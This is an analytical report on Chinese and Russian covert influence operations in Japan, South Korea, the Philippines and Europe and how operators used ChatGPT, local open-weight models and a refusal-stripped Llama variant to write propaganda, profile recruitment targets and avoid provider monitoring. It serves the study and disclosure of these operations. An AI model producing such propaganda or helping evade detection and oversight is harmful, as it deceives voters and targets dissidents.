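ChatGPT's refusal didn't stop the campaign. The user already had the six ideas and wanted help developing them, so the operators lost little without ChatGPT's advice. Two weeks later they had a hashtag, memes and fake accounts. OpenAI thinks they probably turned to Chinese models on their own computers, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*. They could also have done the planning themselves, since none of the six points required AI.

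ChatGPT refused to help with the planning, but it did edit a series of status reports on covert operations for the same user. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the report about Takaichi was one of them. A stricter model would have refused to edit the reports too. But OpenAI learned of the hashtags only because the user pasted the Takaichi report into ChatGPT. If OpenAI had closed the account in mid-October, it would have known about the plan but probably never learned that anyone had carried it out.

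A company therefore has a reason to watch a suspicious user for a while before banning them, even though the user gets some help in the meantime. In this case, the user got help improving the prose of an internal document, and OpenAI got a description of a much larger organization.

### "Cyber special operations"

The user called this work "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against the Chinese Communist Party's critics at home and abroad. One draft report put the number of operators in the user's province at 300, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere in China. Together they used thousands of fake accounts to publish millions of posts on Chinese networks such as Weibo and tens of thousands on more than 300 foreign platforms. Taiwan News reported that OpenAI's Ben Nimmo called the effort "industrialized".

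The user listed more than 100 tactics, many of them harassment rather than persuasion. In one case, operators provoked a dissident on X into arguing, then filed thousands of complaints against his replies so that X would restrict his account. The user also described officers who posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident that his statements had broken the law. In another case, operators forged documents from an American county court to get a platform to remove an account, but did not complete the attempt.

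OpenAI could check some of the user's claims. The user wrote that operators had faked the death of the dissident Jie Lijian, with an obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a hoax in 2023. The user also described a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which published personal details of more than 20 dissidents. OpenAI had found a site with that logo in 2024 and linked it to Spamouflage. In 2023, Meta had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, so the user's account fits what the two companies had found separately. The stories about the immigration officials and the court documents rest only on the user's word.

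The user also described using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal documents, mostly with models that ran locally. These are the user's own claims, and some are modest. In the monthly report about DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, for example, the user wrote only that teams had experimented with those models and with YOLOv8, a program that recognizes objects in images. OpenAI itself observed a request for a plan and a good deal of editing. None of the anti-Takaichi posts it found seemed to come from its models. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told CNN that the case "clearly demonstrates" how China uses AI to improve its information operations. That is fair for the office work, but the best evidence of AI use in the propaganda itself is a Pixiv account that listed four of its five cartoons as AI-generated.

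### Japan's elections

Takaichi called an early election for February 8, 2026 and won by a landslide. When news of the election broke in mid-January, hashtags calling her a traitor and demanding her resignation began to spread on X. The newspaper Nikkei traced them to about 400 accounts that it linked to China, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Over 400 China-Linked Accounts Conducted Online Operations Criticizing Takaichi During Japan's Election*. Nikkei noted that the accounts gave almost no information about their owners, which is weak evidence on its own because many ordinary Japanese users of X are also anonymous.

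The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, gave more detail about its evidence. Its report *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026) describes a network of more than 330 fake accounts, active from December 2025, in six clusters with different targets. One cluster portrayed Takaichi as corrupt and militaristic. It had 35 X accounts and nine channels on the blogging site Tumblr, and called her a "cult-backed" leader, BusinessWorld reported. X's location feature placed several of the network's accounts in Hong Kong or showed that they used the Chinese version of its Android app. The accounts were busiest during Chinese office hours, and FDD thought their tactics resembled Spamouflage's. Most of this evidence concerns the network as a whole, so the link to China is less certain for each cluster. Some of the 35 X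 accounts may be among Nikkei's 400, but nobody has published a comparison.

The evidence of AI use in this election is mainly images. OECD's *AI-Driven Disinformation Campaign Targets Japanese Election* (2026) attributes AI-generated images to the 400 accounts, but a machine wrote that entry and the OECD does not endorse it. According to The Asia Business Daily, the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun examined accounts critical of Takaichi and found apparently AI-generated images alongside others from Chinese blogs and state media. Each account posted very little. A company official told the newspaper that the operators had probably spread similar posts across many accounts because a single account that posted heavily might be locked as spam.

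AI images are weak evidence of a foreign operator. The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation* describes a large number of AI fakes during the same campaign, and YouTube and TikTok reward any video that holds attention. A YouTube channel of AI-generated grandmothers ranting about politics drew nearly six million views.

The evidence about the previous summer's upper house election is weaker still. A cybersecurity company found about 9,400 accounts that behaved like bots, for example by reposting in bulk, according to Asia News Network's *Certain claims spread rapidly on social media during Japan's Upper House election* (2026). Accounts can repost in bulk without a language model, and bulk reposting doesn't show which country they came from.

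China may now rely less on hidden accounts to attack Japan. The Strategist's *Normalising disinformation* (2025), which draws on research by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and Japan Nexus Intelligence, found that Beijing was increasingly attacking Japan through state media and diplomats' accounts. These carry more authority than fake accounts, and Beijing loses little if someone identifies them. Such open attacks can look like an influence operation in the data. The Yomiuri and the Japanese company Sakana AI used a language model to analyze 400,000 posts critical of Japan on X and Weibo. They dated the start of "large-scale information warfare" to six days after Takaichi's remark about Taiwan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Media*. Officials may have needed six days to organize a campaign, or ordinary Chinese users may have become angry once state media took up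 the story. The date alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### South Korea's fake news sites

The best-documented operation in South Korea involved fake newspapers. In November 2023 the National Intelligence Service (NIS), the country's spy agency, announced that it had found 38 Korean-language news sites and suspected two Chinese public relations companies, Haimai and Haixun, of running them. The sites copied articles from real Korean outlets without permission and falsely claimed to belong to the Korea Digital News Association (*Chinese firms operated 38 fake news websites in Korea*, The Korea Times, 2024). The NIS worked with two Korean security companies to find the sites and planned to shut them down (LatestLY, 2023).

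The sites mixed propaganda in with the copied news. *China is running fake news websites in Korea to spread propaganda, NIS says* (이, 2023) gives two examples. In October 2022, one of the sites linked to a video about a "mysterious experiment" at an American military germ laboratory in Korea. In June 2023, a site called Daegu Journal warned that "nuclear waste water" from Japan would affect Korean food, where a neutral report would have written "treated radioactive water".

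The NIS blamed this material on an unidentified organization and did not say that Haimai and Haixun had written it. That organization had also used NewsWire, a press release service in Seoul. Haimai and Haixun may simply have sold space to a customer, whom the public evidence doesn't identify.

In November 2024, Google's threat researchers described GLASSBRIDGE, their name for four Chinese public relations firms that ran hundreds of sham news sites and two newswire services. Haixun and Haimai are two of the four, according to Taiwan News. Google had blocked more than 1,000 of the group's sites from Google News and from Discover, its feed of suggested articles, according to The Record's *Google takes down fake news sites, wire services*. Since Google has no stake in Korean politics, its findings make the NIS's account of the two companies more credible, though they don't show who paid for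 the articles in Korea. Citizen Lab (2024), a research group at the University of Toronto, described similar sites posing as local news outlets and noted that the Chinese government tends to use private firms for such work.

Haixun's business continued after the publicity. Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2025) reports that Google blocked 25 more domains linked to Haixun in early 2025. It says their articles were in Chinese and four European languages, and does not mention Korean. *Glass Onion*, a report by the social network analysis company Graphika, describes Spamouflage accounts promoting fake news sites of the same type.

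No one has shown that a language model wrote for the Korean sites, and their owners hardly needed one to copy articles. The method is also older than ChatGPT. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, *Pro-PRC “HaiEnergy” Information Operations Campaign Leverages Infrastructure from Public Relations Firm* (Serabian and Kapellmann Zafra, 2022) described at least 72 such sites in 11 languages. A model would make it cheaper to rewrite the stolen articles so that nobody could find the originals, but the benefit would be small because the business already worked without one.

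### The dispute over Naver comments

In South Korea, the debate over foreign influence is more about comments on news articles than about fake newspapers. Most South Koreans read the news on Naver, a portal that carries articles from the main outlets with readers' comments underneath. Readers vote on the comments, and those with the highest share of likes rise to the top, so a group that gets its comments there can make its opinion look like the public's.

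The largest study of foreign activity on Naver is *Cross-National Information Attacks* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany. The researchers started with 70 accounts that the Institute for National Security Strategy, a Korean research institute, had identified in 2024 as foreign actors. They then collected comments by everyone who followed those accounts, was followed by them or had commented on the same articles, for a total of 112 million comments by about four million users from April 2006 to March 2025.

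Three of the researchers labeled a sample of about 1,500 comments by whether the writer seemed foreign, whether the comment praised or condemned someone in moral terms, and which country it was about. They counted a comment as trolling if a seemingly foreign writer condemned South Korea or its allies, or praised the foreign state or its partners. The paper calls this state only a "major neighboring state", but details such as its retaliation over an American missile defense system in Korea point to China. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the labels and had it label about 50,000 more comments. They then trained a much smaller model on the results to process the rest. A separate program judged each user by 24 features, including how often they repeated themselves and whether they followed the 70 known accounts.

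A KAIST study flagged 23,998 online accounts suspected of foreign-linked influence, or 0.59% of the total. They rarely praised China and mostly condemned Korea, and their most popular comments attacked presidents and party leaders of both left and right. About 51% more of them started commenting in election periods than at other times (Nam, 2026, *KAIST study flags 24,000 online accounts suspected of foreign-linked influence*). The biggest jump came in May 2017, when 635 new suspect accounts appeared as Koreans elected a successor to the impeached President Park Geun-hye.

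The flagged accounts are a program's predictions, and the team warns, with good reason, against treating them as verified state actors. The program scored well (an F1 of 0.94, where 1 is perfect), but the test had only 151 users, of whom 81 were ordinary people. That is too few to measure a false alarm rate as low as 0.5%, which among four million users would wrongly flag about 20,000 accounts, nearly as many as the study found. The comment classifier also labelled an average of 31% of an unflagged user's comments as coming from a suspected foreigner, which is hard to believe of a Korean news site. The definition of trolling would also include a Chinese student in Seoul who is sincerely angry about Korean politics.

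Kim and colleagues found that the daily activity of the flagged accounts tracked that of the 70 known trolls more closely than other users' activity did (a correlation of 0.81 against 0.65). The program had not used this timing to choose the accounts, so it is separate evidence. But sincere Chinese nationalists would also comment more whenever the two countries quarreled. The study is good evidence that many accounts behave like the known trolls, but much weaker evidence that one organization controls them.

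The study contains almost nothing about whether operators use language models. The suspicious comments peaked in 2018, long before these tools were widely available. The 70 known accounts had posted an average of 5,091 comments each. The team took this as a sign of automation, but a person who wrote three comments a day would reach that number in under five years.

The method may also work less well against operators who do use a model. Besides where a comment came from, the labelers looked at unusual grammar and Chinese turns of phrase, which a language model can remove from a Korean text in seconds. When the team had a language model paraphrase its test comments, the classifier did about as well as before, but the writer's region was such an obvious clue that the wording may not have mattered much. An operator who disguised both region and wording would be harder to catch.

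### Why there is so little evidence from South Korea

The KAIST data end in March 2025, so they cover neither the presidential election of June 2025 nor the local elections of June 2026. No published case seems to document a foreign operator using a language model to influence Korean voters in either election. The only Korean-language case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) was a hacking operation, and North Korea's use of AI to forge identities and win remote jobs is infiltration rather than propaganda.

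Little may have happened in South Korea, but it would be hard to tell if a lot had. Much of the country's online debate takes place on Naver and in private chats on KakaoTalk, its main messaging app. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which publish most of the findings on covert operations, see little of either. Researchers can collect Naver's public comments, but only the company has the login records that could show who controls an account. Some Korean news about AI propaganda is also secondhand. For example, *가짜계정 만들어 흔든다…중국·이란, ‘AI 여론조작’ 자율 수행* (홍, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that Chinese and Iranian state actors and Israeli companies were using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to manipulate social media almost autonomously. That report is a reason to look for such agents in Korea, but it isn't evidence that they are operating there.

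Politics makes the subject harder to study in South Korea. Supporters of Yoon Suk Yeol, the conservative president who lost office in April 2025 after declaring martial law, have claimed that China helped to rig Korean elections, so their opponents tend to regard any talk of Chinese interference as a conspiracy theory. Kim and colleagues said they left the neighboring state unnamed to keep the focus on technical matters, but their choice also shows how delicate the subject is.

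### "Nine-emdash Line" in the Philippines

Of the three countries, the Philippines has the clearest observed case of propaganda written with a language model. China claims most of the South China Sea, inside a boundary known as the nine-dash line, and the Philippines and Vietnam reject the claim. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes a small network of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, whose users generated posts in bulk about countries involved in the dispute. The name also refers to the em dashes that ChatGPT left in the text.

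The posts about the South China Sea were in English and accused Vietnam of damaging the environment there. OpenAI did not explain why operators would choose this angle, but it could serve China by drawing attention away from China's own island building and by giving Filipinos, many of whom read English, a reason to resent another country that opposes Beijing's claim.

The posts about the Philippines targeted President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who has resisted China's claims. They alleged that he had been caught using drugs and had manipulated elections. Some included a video, not made with OpenAI's models, that supposedly showed the drug use. The Philippine government had already denounced it as a deepfake or digitally altered. The operators used ChatGPT to write new text to go with the existing fake, much as the Chinese content farm in Taiwan used a model to rewrite an existing article.

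The same users wrote Cantonese posts against Hong Kong's democracy activists and, less often, English posts about American politics. In one exchange, an account in the network insulted two activists and another defended them. ChatGPT had written both comments. The operators may have wanted the conversation to look real, or someone may have made a mistake.

The operators also asked ChatGPT for advice on starting a TikTok challenge, and for a script, background music and pictures to go with it. OpenAI hadn't seen that before, and it found the resulting challenge on TikTok. They also made more routine research requests, asking for obscure forums in Europe, America and Southeast Asia, and for lists of common Tibetan names, which other operators have used for fake accounts. A search engine would have returned much the same, so OpenAI judged that ChatGPT had made the operators' work more convenient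 without giving them new abilities.

The personas were crude, with stock photographs or default usernames, and OpenAI placed the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale. It saw similarities to Spamouflage but no technical link. The Philippine news site Philstar.com independently found part of the network on X. Those accounts kept posting after OpenAI had banned their operators from ChatGPT. The plan against Takaichi also continued after the refusal in October 2025.

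Chinese accounts were still attacking Marcos in early 2026. One of the six clusters FDD found was spreading Philippine protest hashtags and presenting him as an illegitimate president. FDD did not report that this cluster used a language model.

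## What has been found in Europe?

The best-documented covert propaganda in Europe is Russian, and its main purpose is to weaken support for Ukraine. The heaviest known user of a language model is Storm-1516, which relies on hundreds of imitation news sites full of rewritten articles. Its operators appear to run the model on their own servers, where no AI provider can monitor its use. OpenAI has documented smaller Russian operations, including one that used ChatGPT to write about Germany's 2025 election.

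### How a Storm-1516 story travels

Storm-1516, as Microsoft named it, has been active since at least August 2023 and spreads invented scandals, mostly as videos. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, analyzed 77 of its operations in a report published in May 2025 by the agency's parent body, the SGDSN. Thirty-five attacked Ukraine, often by claiming that President Volodymyr Zelensky and his circle had spent Western aid on yachts, villas or a casino. The rest targeted Western politicians, exiled Russian dissidents, and elections in the European Union, France, the United States and Germany.

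The operators usually start a story with a video, posted from an account they created for it, in which a supposed whistleblower or journalist makes the accusation. VIGINUM estimates that in more than half of the operations, the operators recruited people, very probably amateur actors, to speak or appear. They then write the story up as an article and get a foreign news site, generally in Africa or the Middle East, to run it so that it looks like independent reporting. Finally, pro-Russian influencers, paid accounts and CopyCop, the network of imitation news sites, spread the story to its intended audience.

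One of these stories was that Germany would take in 1.9 million Kenyan workers. It appeared on Tuko, a Kenyan site, labelled "sponsored". Another outlet, The South African, admitted that a middleman had paid it about 620 euros to publish an article.

This process does not require a language model, though since early 2024 the operators have used other AI tools to fake faces and voices.

### How CopyCop rewrites the news

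By March 2025 VIGINUM had tied 293 sites, some of them defunct, to CopyCop. Most pose as news outlets, and some use the names of local papers that no longer exist. A language model writes the articles they publish between scandals.

In May 2024 the American security company Recorded Future (2024) concluded from traces of the operators' instructions in published articles that the operators have a model rewrite articles from real outlets with a political slant. In February 2025 a sham American news site published, by mistake, a passage in which the model had restated its task, which was to rewrite a text, keep all the details and return the result as JSON, a format that software can read automatically. The articles therefore probably go from the model to the website without anyone reading them. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a ten-point checklist found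 in a French article. The checklist called for condemning President Emmanuel Macron, writing positively about Vladimir Putin and leaving out the names of other media.

A Chinese content farm made the same kind of mistake in Taiwan, but the CopyCop evidence is stronger. The text left in the Taiwanese post was only a request for a local version of an article, whereas the French checklist specifies a political position. Similar leftover text has also turned up on dozens of CopyCop's sites, and investigators know who runs them.

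Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) identifies the model as probably a version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, altered to refuse fewer requests. Much of the evidence comes from John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who moved to Russia in 2016 and very likely operates the sites. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". He mentioned an uncensored version of Llama and said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to fine-tune models on. In June he told French journalists that he ran his own models, and their footage showed a script that calls Ollama, a program for running them.

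Dougan likes attention, so his word alone would be weak evidence, but the slips on his sites fit what he said. The exact version of the model is less certain, because Recorded Future relied partly on output from the model that gave January 2023 as the end of its knowledge, and such output is often wrong.

The methods for removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions. Recorded Future thinks this is one reason why CopyCop's operators keep publishing their private model's mistakes.

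### What the rewritten articles are for

The model lets CopyCop publish a large number of articles. In 2024 it published more than 19,000 a month, mainly for readers in the United States, Britain and France, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. In 2025 Recorded Future found at least 200 new sites, 141 of which posed as French outlets. The model also makes it easier to add languages. Some of the new sites belonged to an invented fact-checking organization, "Truefact", and published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had not used before.

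Most of this is filler, meant to make a site look like a working newspaper until the operators need it for a fabricated story. Many sites never publish one. Of 35 American-themed sites the operators registered in January 2025, only six had published the network's own fabrications or been mentioned on social media by September. The rewritten articles have also attracted little attention, as Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* noted in June 2024.

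The fabricated stories get many more views. NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* reports 55.8 million views for five false stories about France between December 2024 and March 2025. It found only one such story in the previous four months, with 845,000 views. So although the language model produces most of the network's text, it probably produces little of what people see.

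CopyCop's operators have put at least one invented story through the model, as well as filler. After Ukrainian drones struck Russian airbases in June 2025, a CopyCop site ran an "exclusive" on Russia's supposed plans for a huge retaliation. It ended with a note explaining that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary".

### Who runs Storm-1516

Recorded Future treats CopyCop and Storm-1516 as two names for one network. VIGINUM treats them as separate because other Russian operations also publish on CopyCop's sites. VIGINUM's distinction is more useful for judging the use of AI, since the leftover instructions show how the operators fill the sites but not how they make the videos.

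VIGINUM confirmed Dougan's role from technical links between the sites and his personal projects. He registered at least 84 of the domain names on a single day in May 2024. It is less clear who directs and pays him. Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, helped him get a server for generating text and deepfakes, according to documents that The Washington Post obtained from a European intelligence service. In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, for directing and subsidizing deepfakes about American candidates. VIGINUM found close links between Dougan and the center but could not confirm that the center took a direct part.

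The VIGINUM summary calls Yury Khoroshenky, whom others have accused of financing and coordinating the operation, only a "potential" officer of the GRU's Unit 29155. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) went further and blamed Russia for all 77 operations. Bloomberg later reported that Unit 29155 had paid for the servers and the AI tools behind the videos, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*. Bloomberg cited research by Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source, but the finding is consistent with the documents in The Washington Post.

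In December 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Dougan for running the fake sites. Russia gave him a medal the same month.

### Germany's 2025 election

Chancellor Olaf Scholz's coalition collapsed in November 2024, and Germany called an early election for February 23, 2025. CopyCop's operators began registering German site names within days. By January 5 they had 94 sites, according to Recorded Future's *Stimmen aus Moskau* (2025). The sites stayed mostly idle until January 7, when 74 of them published 443 posts.

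The operators probably copied the articles from outlets as different as Der Spiegel, a mainstream news magazine, and Junge Welt, a Marxist newspaper. They also used Deutschland Kurier, which has ties to the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). The sites gave the AfD and its leader, Alice Weidel, extra coverage. The evidence that a language model rewrote these articles is stray formatting code in their headlines and text. This is weaker evidence than a leaked instruction, because other software could also leave code behind, but what the network has done elsewhere makes a model the likely explanation.

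Storm-1516's fabricated stories first targeted Robert Habeck, the Greens' candidate for chancellor. One video accused him and another Green politician, Claudia Roth, of helping Ukrainians steal 50 paintings from a Berlin museum. In February the operators turned to Friedrich Merz, the conservative candidate, and also claimed that the AfD was missing from ballot papers. Recorded Future describes the network's targeted material as human-crafted, and has not shown that a language model wrote these stories.

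Other Russian operations were active at the same time. Doppelganger, whose operators had used ChatGPT in 2024, set up seven new German news brands and cloned the websites of Der Spiegel and Welt. The people behind Operation Overload used AI to clone voices and made fake news videos and fake police videos, some of which urged Germans to stay away from the polls for their own safety.

The clearest evidence of a language model in the campaign comes from OpenAI's June 2025 report, which calls the operation "Helgoland Bite". Its operators used ChatGPT accounts that appeared to be in Russia to write German text about the election and against NATO and the United States. Some of it appeared on a Telegram channel called "Nachhall von Helgoland" (Echo of Helgoland, after a German island in the North Sea), which posed as independent local news and had 1,755 subscribers. A site in the Pravda network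 regularly reposted the channel's content word for word. The operators also wrote for an X account with more than 27,000 followers that supported the AfD. In one post, the account's supposed German owner called for a "DOGE ministry", named after Elon Musk's cost-cutting office in Washington, to judge whether politicians were fit for their jobs.

The same users asked ChatGPT to translate short messages from Russian into German. Some seemed to be about when to post, and others mentioned payments. They also asked for public information about German opposition activists and bloggers, including how to contact them. This suggests the operators were working with German speakers, or hoped to, but OpenAI did not say whether anyone received the messages or any money.

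This is an observed use of language models, but the operation was small, and OpenAI placed it toward the upper end of Category Two on the Breakout Scale. OpenAI did not name the organization behind the accounts and published nothing connecting them to Storm-1516.

### The International Burke Institute

The operators of the International Burke Institute took a slower approach. They registered its website in February 2025, the month of the German election, and gave the institute an address in Israel. They claimed the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI exposed the operation in August 2026.

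The operators had copied nearly all the articles OpenAI sampled. One was a paper on migration from the Migration Policy Institute, an American research organization. They credited it to Kate Howell, a professor of food chemistry in Australia, and used her real photograph on the author page.

The institute's "sovereignty index" was its only original product. It claimed to measure how independent each country was, and the operators used it to insult governments under the guise of ranking them. In the accompanying reports, they claimed that France had been "opened like a safe" and was being sold off in parts. They claimed that even the United States, which they ranked first in the world, had given up some of its independence when President Trump visited Beijing.

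The operators used ChatGPT for posts promoting the institute on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and for replies that typically asked real Substack users to follow it. One operator also wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (Lame Duck), which criticized Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, France, Poland, Turkey and the United States, and repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of the channels' activity.

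OpenAI can tell that its own models did not write the website, but not whether another model did. The sponsor is also unknown. A few real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, and OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the ChatGPT users in Russia.

OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three, a step above the German election case. The operators had worked hardest to make the institute's own accounts respectable, but these had few followers. The Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 each.

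### Moldova, Armenia, Hungary and France

Elsewhere, investigators have linked operations to elections without showing that a model wrote the propaganda. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a CopyCop site impersonated the Romanian journalist Radu Dumitrescu, publishing an article under his name that claimed the mayor of Chișinău had accused President Maia Sandu of embezzling American energy aid. The Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian group founded by the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, published an "investigation" claiming that Sandu's party was preparing to rig the vote. A French version appeared on a Truefact site. A model could easily have translated it, but Recorded Future does not identify one.

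Armenia became a target more than a year before its 2026 elections. In April 2025 Storm-1516 spread a video, probably a deepfake, of a girl accusing Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan of sexual abuse. That June a site posing as Armenia's Green Party accused a French nuclear company of plotting to bury waste in an Armenian national park. It cited another CopyCop site as "French media reports", so the invented story appeared to have two independent sources. *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), from DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, also connects Storm-1516 with the Armenian elections.

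There is less evidence about Hungary. In April 2026, Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, listed it among the countries where the network had been accused of election interference. The accusation includes little detail about methods. These operations also have links to Poland and Romania, but the Polish Telegram logo and Dumitrescu's stolen name are not evidence of a campaign in either country's elections.

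Pro-Russian operations targeted France's local elections in March 2026, and VIGINUM had spotted one of them more than a year before the vote. A different kind of operation, which VIGINUM calls Rokh Solis, also targeted the elections. VIGINUM found that it resembled the work of Blackcore, an Israeli company that sells online influence, according to an interview published by the French research institute IRIS (2026). VIGINUM could not trace a client, and the evidence does not show that a language model was used.

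Money may matter more than AI in the current campaigns against France. In *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*, a French official describes a shift from using bots to paying cooperative accounts for each click.

| Case | Use of a language model | Evidence of who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| CopyCop's rewritten articles | Inferred from leaked instructions, and claimed by Dougan | Strong for Dougan, good for Russian state support |
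| Storm-1516's videos | Not shown; some have AI-made faces or voices | Good for people close to the Russian government |
| Helgoland Bite, Germany | Observed | Accounts apparently in Russia, organization unknown |
| International Burke Institute | Observed, for promotion and Telegram posts only | Accounts very likely in Russia, sponsor unknown |
| Stories about Moldova and Armenia | Not shown for the individual stories | Good for CopyCop and its partners |
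| Storm-1516 in Hungary | Not shown | An accusation with little public detail |
| Rokh Solis, France | Not shown | Possible Israeli company, client unknown |

### Russian and Chinese operations compared

Russian and Chinese operators use ChatGPT for much the same tasks. Both also seem to run open-weight models privately, but the evidence is stronger for the Russians. The model's mistakes were visible in what the Russian operation CopyCop published, whereas the user with links to Chinese police only wrote that local teams had tried DeepSeek and Qwen.

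The Russian operations put more effort into building outlets. CopyCop's newspapers, the Burke Institute and the German Telegram channels all have names and subjects that could outlast a single story. Chinese operators more often use a model to make it look as if many people are commenting. In an operation that OpenAI named "Sneer Review", ChatGPT users probably in China wrote dozens of comments in Chinese attacking *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese game about resisting the Communist Party. They then had the model write an article reporting a widespread backlash against the game. This is observed use of a model, unlike the evidence from Taiwan's 2026 elections. The same users wrote 220 comments for a TikTok video that smeared a Pakistani activist, and the video displayed only 199 comments in total.

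This contrast has exceptions. Haixun and Haimai, the Chinese companies linked to the fake Korean newspapers, built news outlets too, but their sites copied articles, whereas CopyCop rewrites them. Chinese operators also posed as a European news organization, "Focus Lens News", mainly to collect intelligence.

The Russian operations in Europe and the Chinese operations in Asia have different political aims. The Russian operations constantly return to the subject of Ukraine, and in Germany they backed a particular party. The Chinese operations mostly try to punish people who oppose Beijing, such as Takaichi, Marcos and the DPP's candidates. Russian operators also pay outsiders more visibly, including African news sites and influencers. In the Asian cases, the evidence of payment consists of some spending on advertising and an unverified claim about Japanese influencers.

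Part of the difference may come from who is investigating. VIGINUM has spent years mapping Russian networks in French, and journalists and researchers in Germany have done similar work. They can find a Russian network's websites and payments even when it never uses ChatGPT. Much of what outsiders know about the Chinese campaigns against Japan and the Philippines comes from operators who happened to use OpenAI's model, so that evidence includes more prompts and fewer payment records.

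## Are language models used to recruit insiders and probe institutions?

Some of the people who write covert propaganda with ChatGPT also use it to look for informants. OpenAI has described two small groups, both probably in China, that posed as consultants or journalists and used ChatGPT to draft or translate messages to possible sources. It found no evidence that either group recruited anyone. European security services have warned for years about Chinese recruiters on LinkedIn, but their public warnings include no evidence that the recruiters used language models. Suspected North Korean operators have used ChatGPT to apply for jobs abroad under false identities and, in one case, to forge a South Korean military identity card.

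### How a fake consultancy recruits

The fullest public description of the method is *Safeguarding our secrets*, a bulletin issued in June 2026 by the Five Eyes security services of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to the bulletin, Chinese military intelligence officers, or people working for them, pose as staff of consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms that claim to be based outside China. They advertise for foreign policy or defense analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, then rank the applicants by how likely they are to have access to sensitive information. They hold any interviews online and may ask applicants about their government contacts or, if they are in the military, their unit and home base.

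The applicant first writes a trial report on an ordinary subject, such as China's relations with another country. The recruiter then says the client needs more privileged information, and usually moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging app eventually. The applicant receives from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, often from the account of someone they have never met. By the time the recruiter asks for a secret, the applicant may already have taken money for harmless work. Academics, journalists and freelance writers are targets too, because an intelligence service can combine unclassified details into a fuller picture.

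Spies were approaching potential recruits in large numbers before ChatGPT, so a large number of approaches is not a sign of AI. In 2017 German intelligence warned that China had contacted more than 10,000 Germans through LinkedIn, according to Fortune (2018). The China Project's *TikTok is the focus of U.S. lawmakers* cites a French report of 4,000 approaches to members of the country's government and business elite, and a 2021 British warning that spies had tried to contact more than 10,000 people in the United Kingdom, though the British government did not name China.

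### What a model makes cheaper

Researchers at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) argue that AI tools help spies find the right people in large amounts of online data and tailor content to them, which used to take much more labor. They argue only that this is possible, and don't present it as evidence that any service has done it.

Casoria and Romano (2026), in *Social-HUMINT*, tested a system built on language models that profiles people from their public Facebook and LinkedIn pages. Fourteen cybersecurity professionals agreed to be profiled. The system extracted the facts on their pages, then inferred traits they had not stated, such as their communication style and concern for privacy. When the participants checked the results, the system scored 97.3% on extracting facts (an F1 score, which penalizes both errors and omissions) and 4.73 out of 5 on its inferences, at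 negligible cost. It also predicted better than chance how each person would rank a set of personalized approaches.

The experiment shows that profiling now costs little, but profiling is only part of recruitment. The researchers did not try to deceive the participants, who came from their own network and all had public profiles on both sites. A recruiter also needs to know who has access to secrets and who would sell them, which few officials post online.

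A language model saves recruiters the most effort on the first message, and clumsy language is no longer a reliable warning sign. The model probably saves them less once a target replies, because they still have to appear at interviews, move money without attracting attention and decide how far to push the target.

### The Nimbus Hub emails

The most detailed case, which OpenAI published in February 2026 and named "Silver Lining Playbook", had American targets. The users of a few ChatGPT accounts drafted English emails in the name of employees of "Nimbus Hub Consulting", supposedly a company in Hong Kong. But they wrote their prompts in simplified characters, which are uncommon in Hong Kong, connected through VPNs and worked mainland office hours. The company had a website, since taken offline, and some of the people on its "Our Team" page had matching LinkedIn profiles.

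The users addressed the emails to state-level officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. The drafts praised the recipients' public-sector experience, offered good pay for vaguely described policy advice and proposed a video call. One user uploaded screenshots of the LinkedIn profile of an American living in Shanghai and told ChatGPT to use them to personalize the email. This is the kind of tailoring that Casoria and Romano measured, except that a person picked the target and copied the profile by hand.

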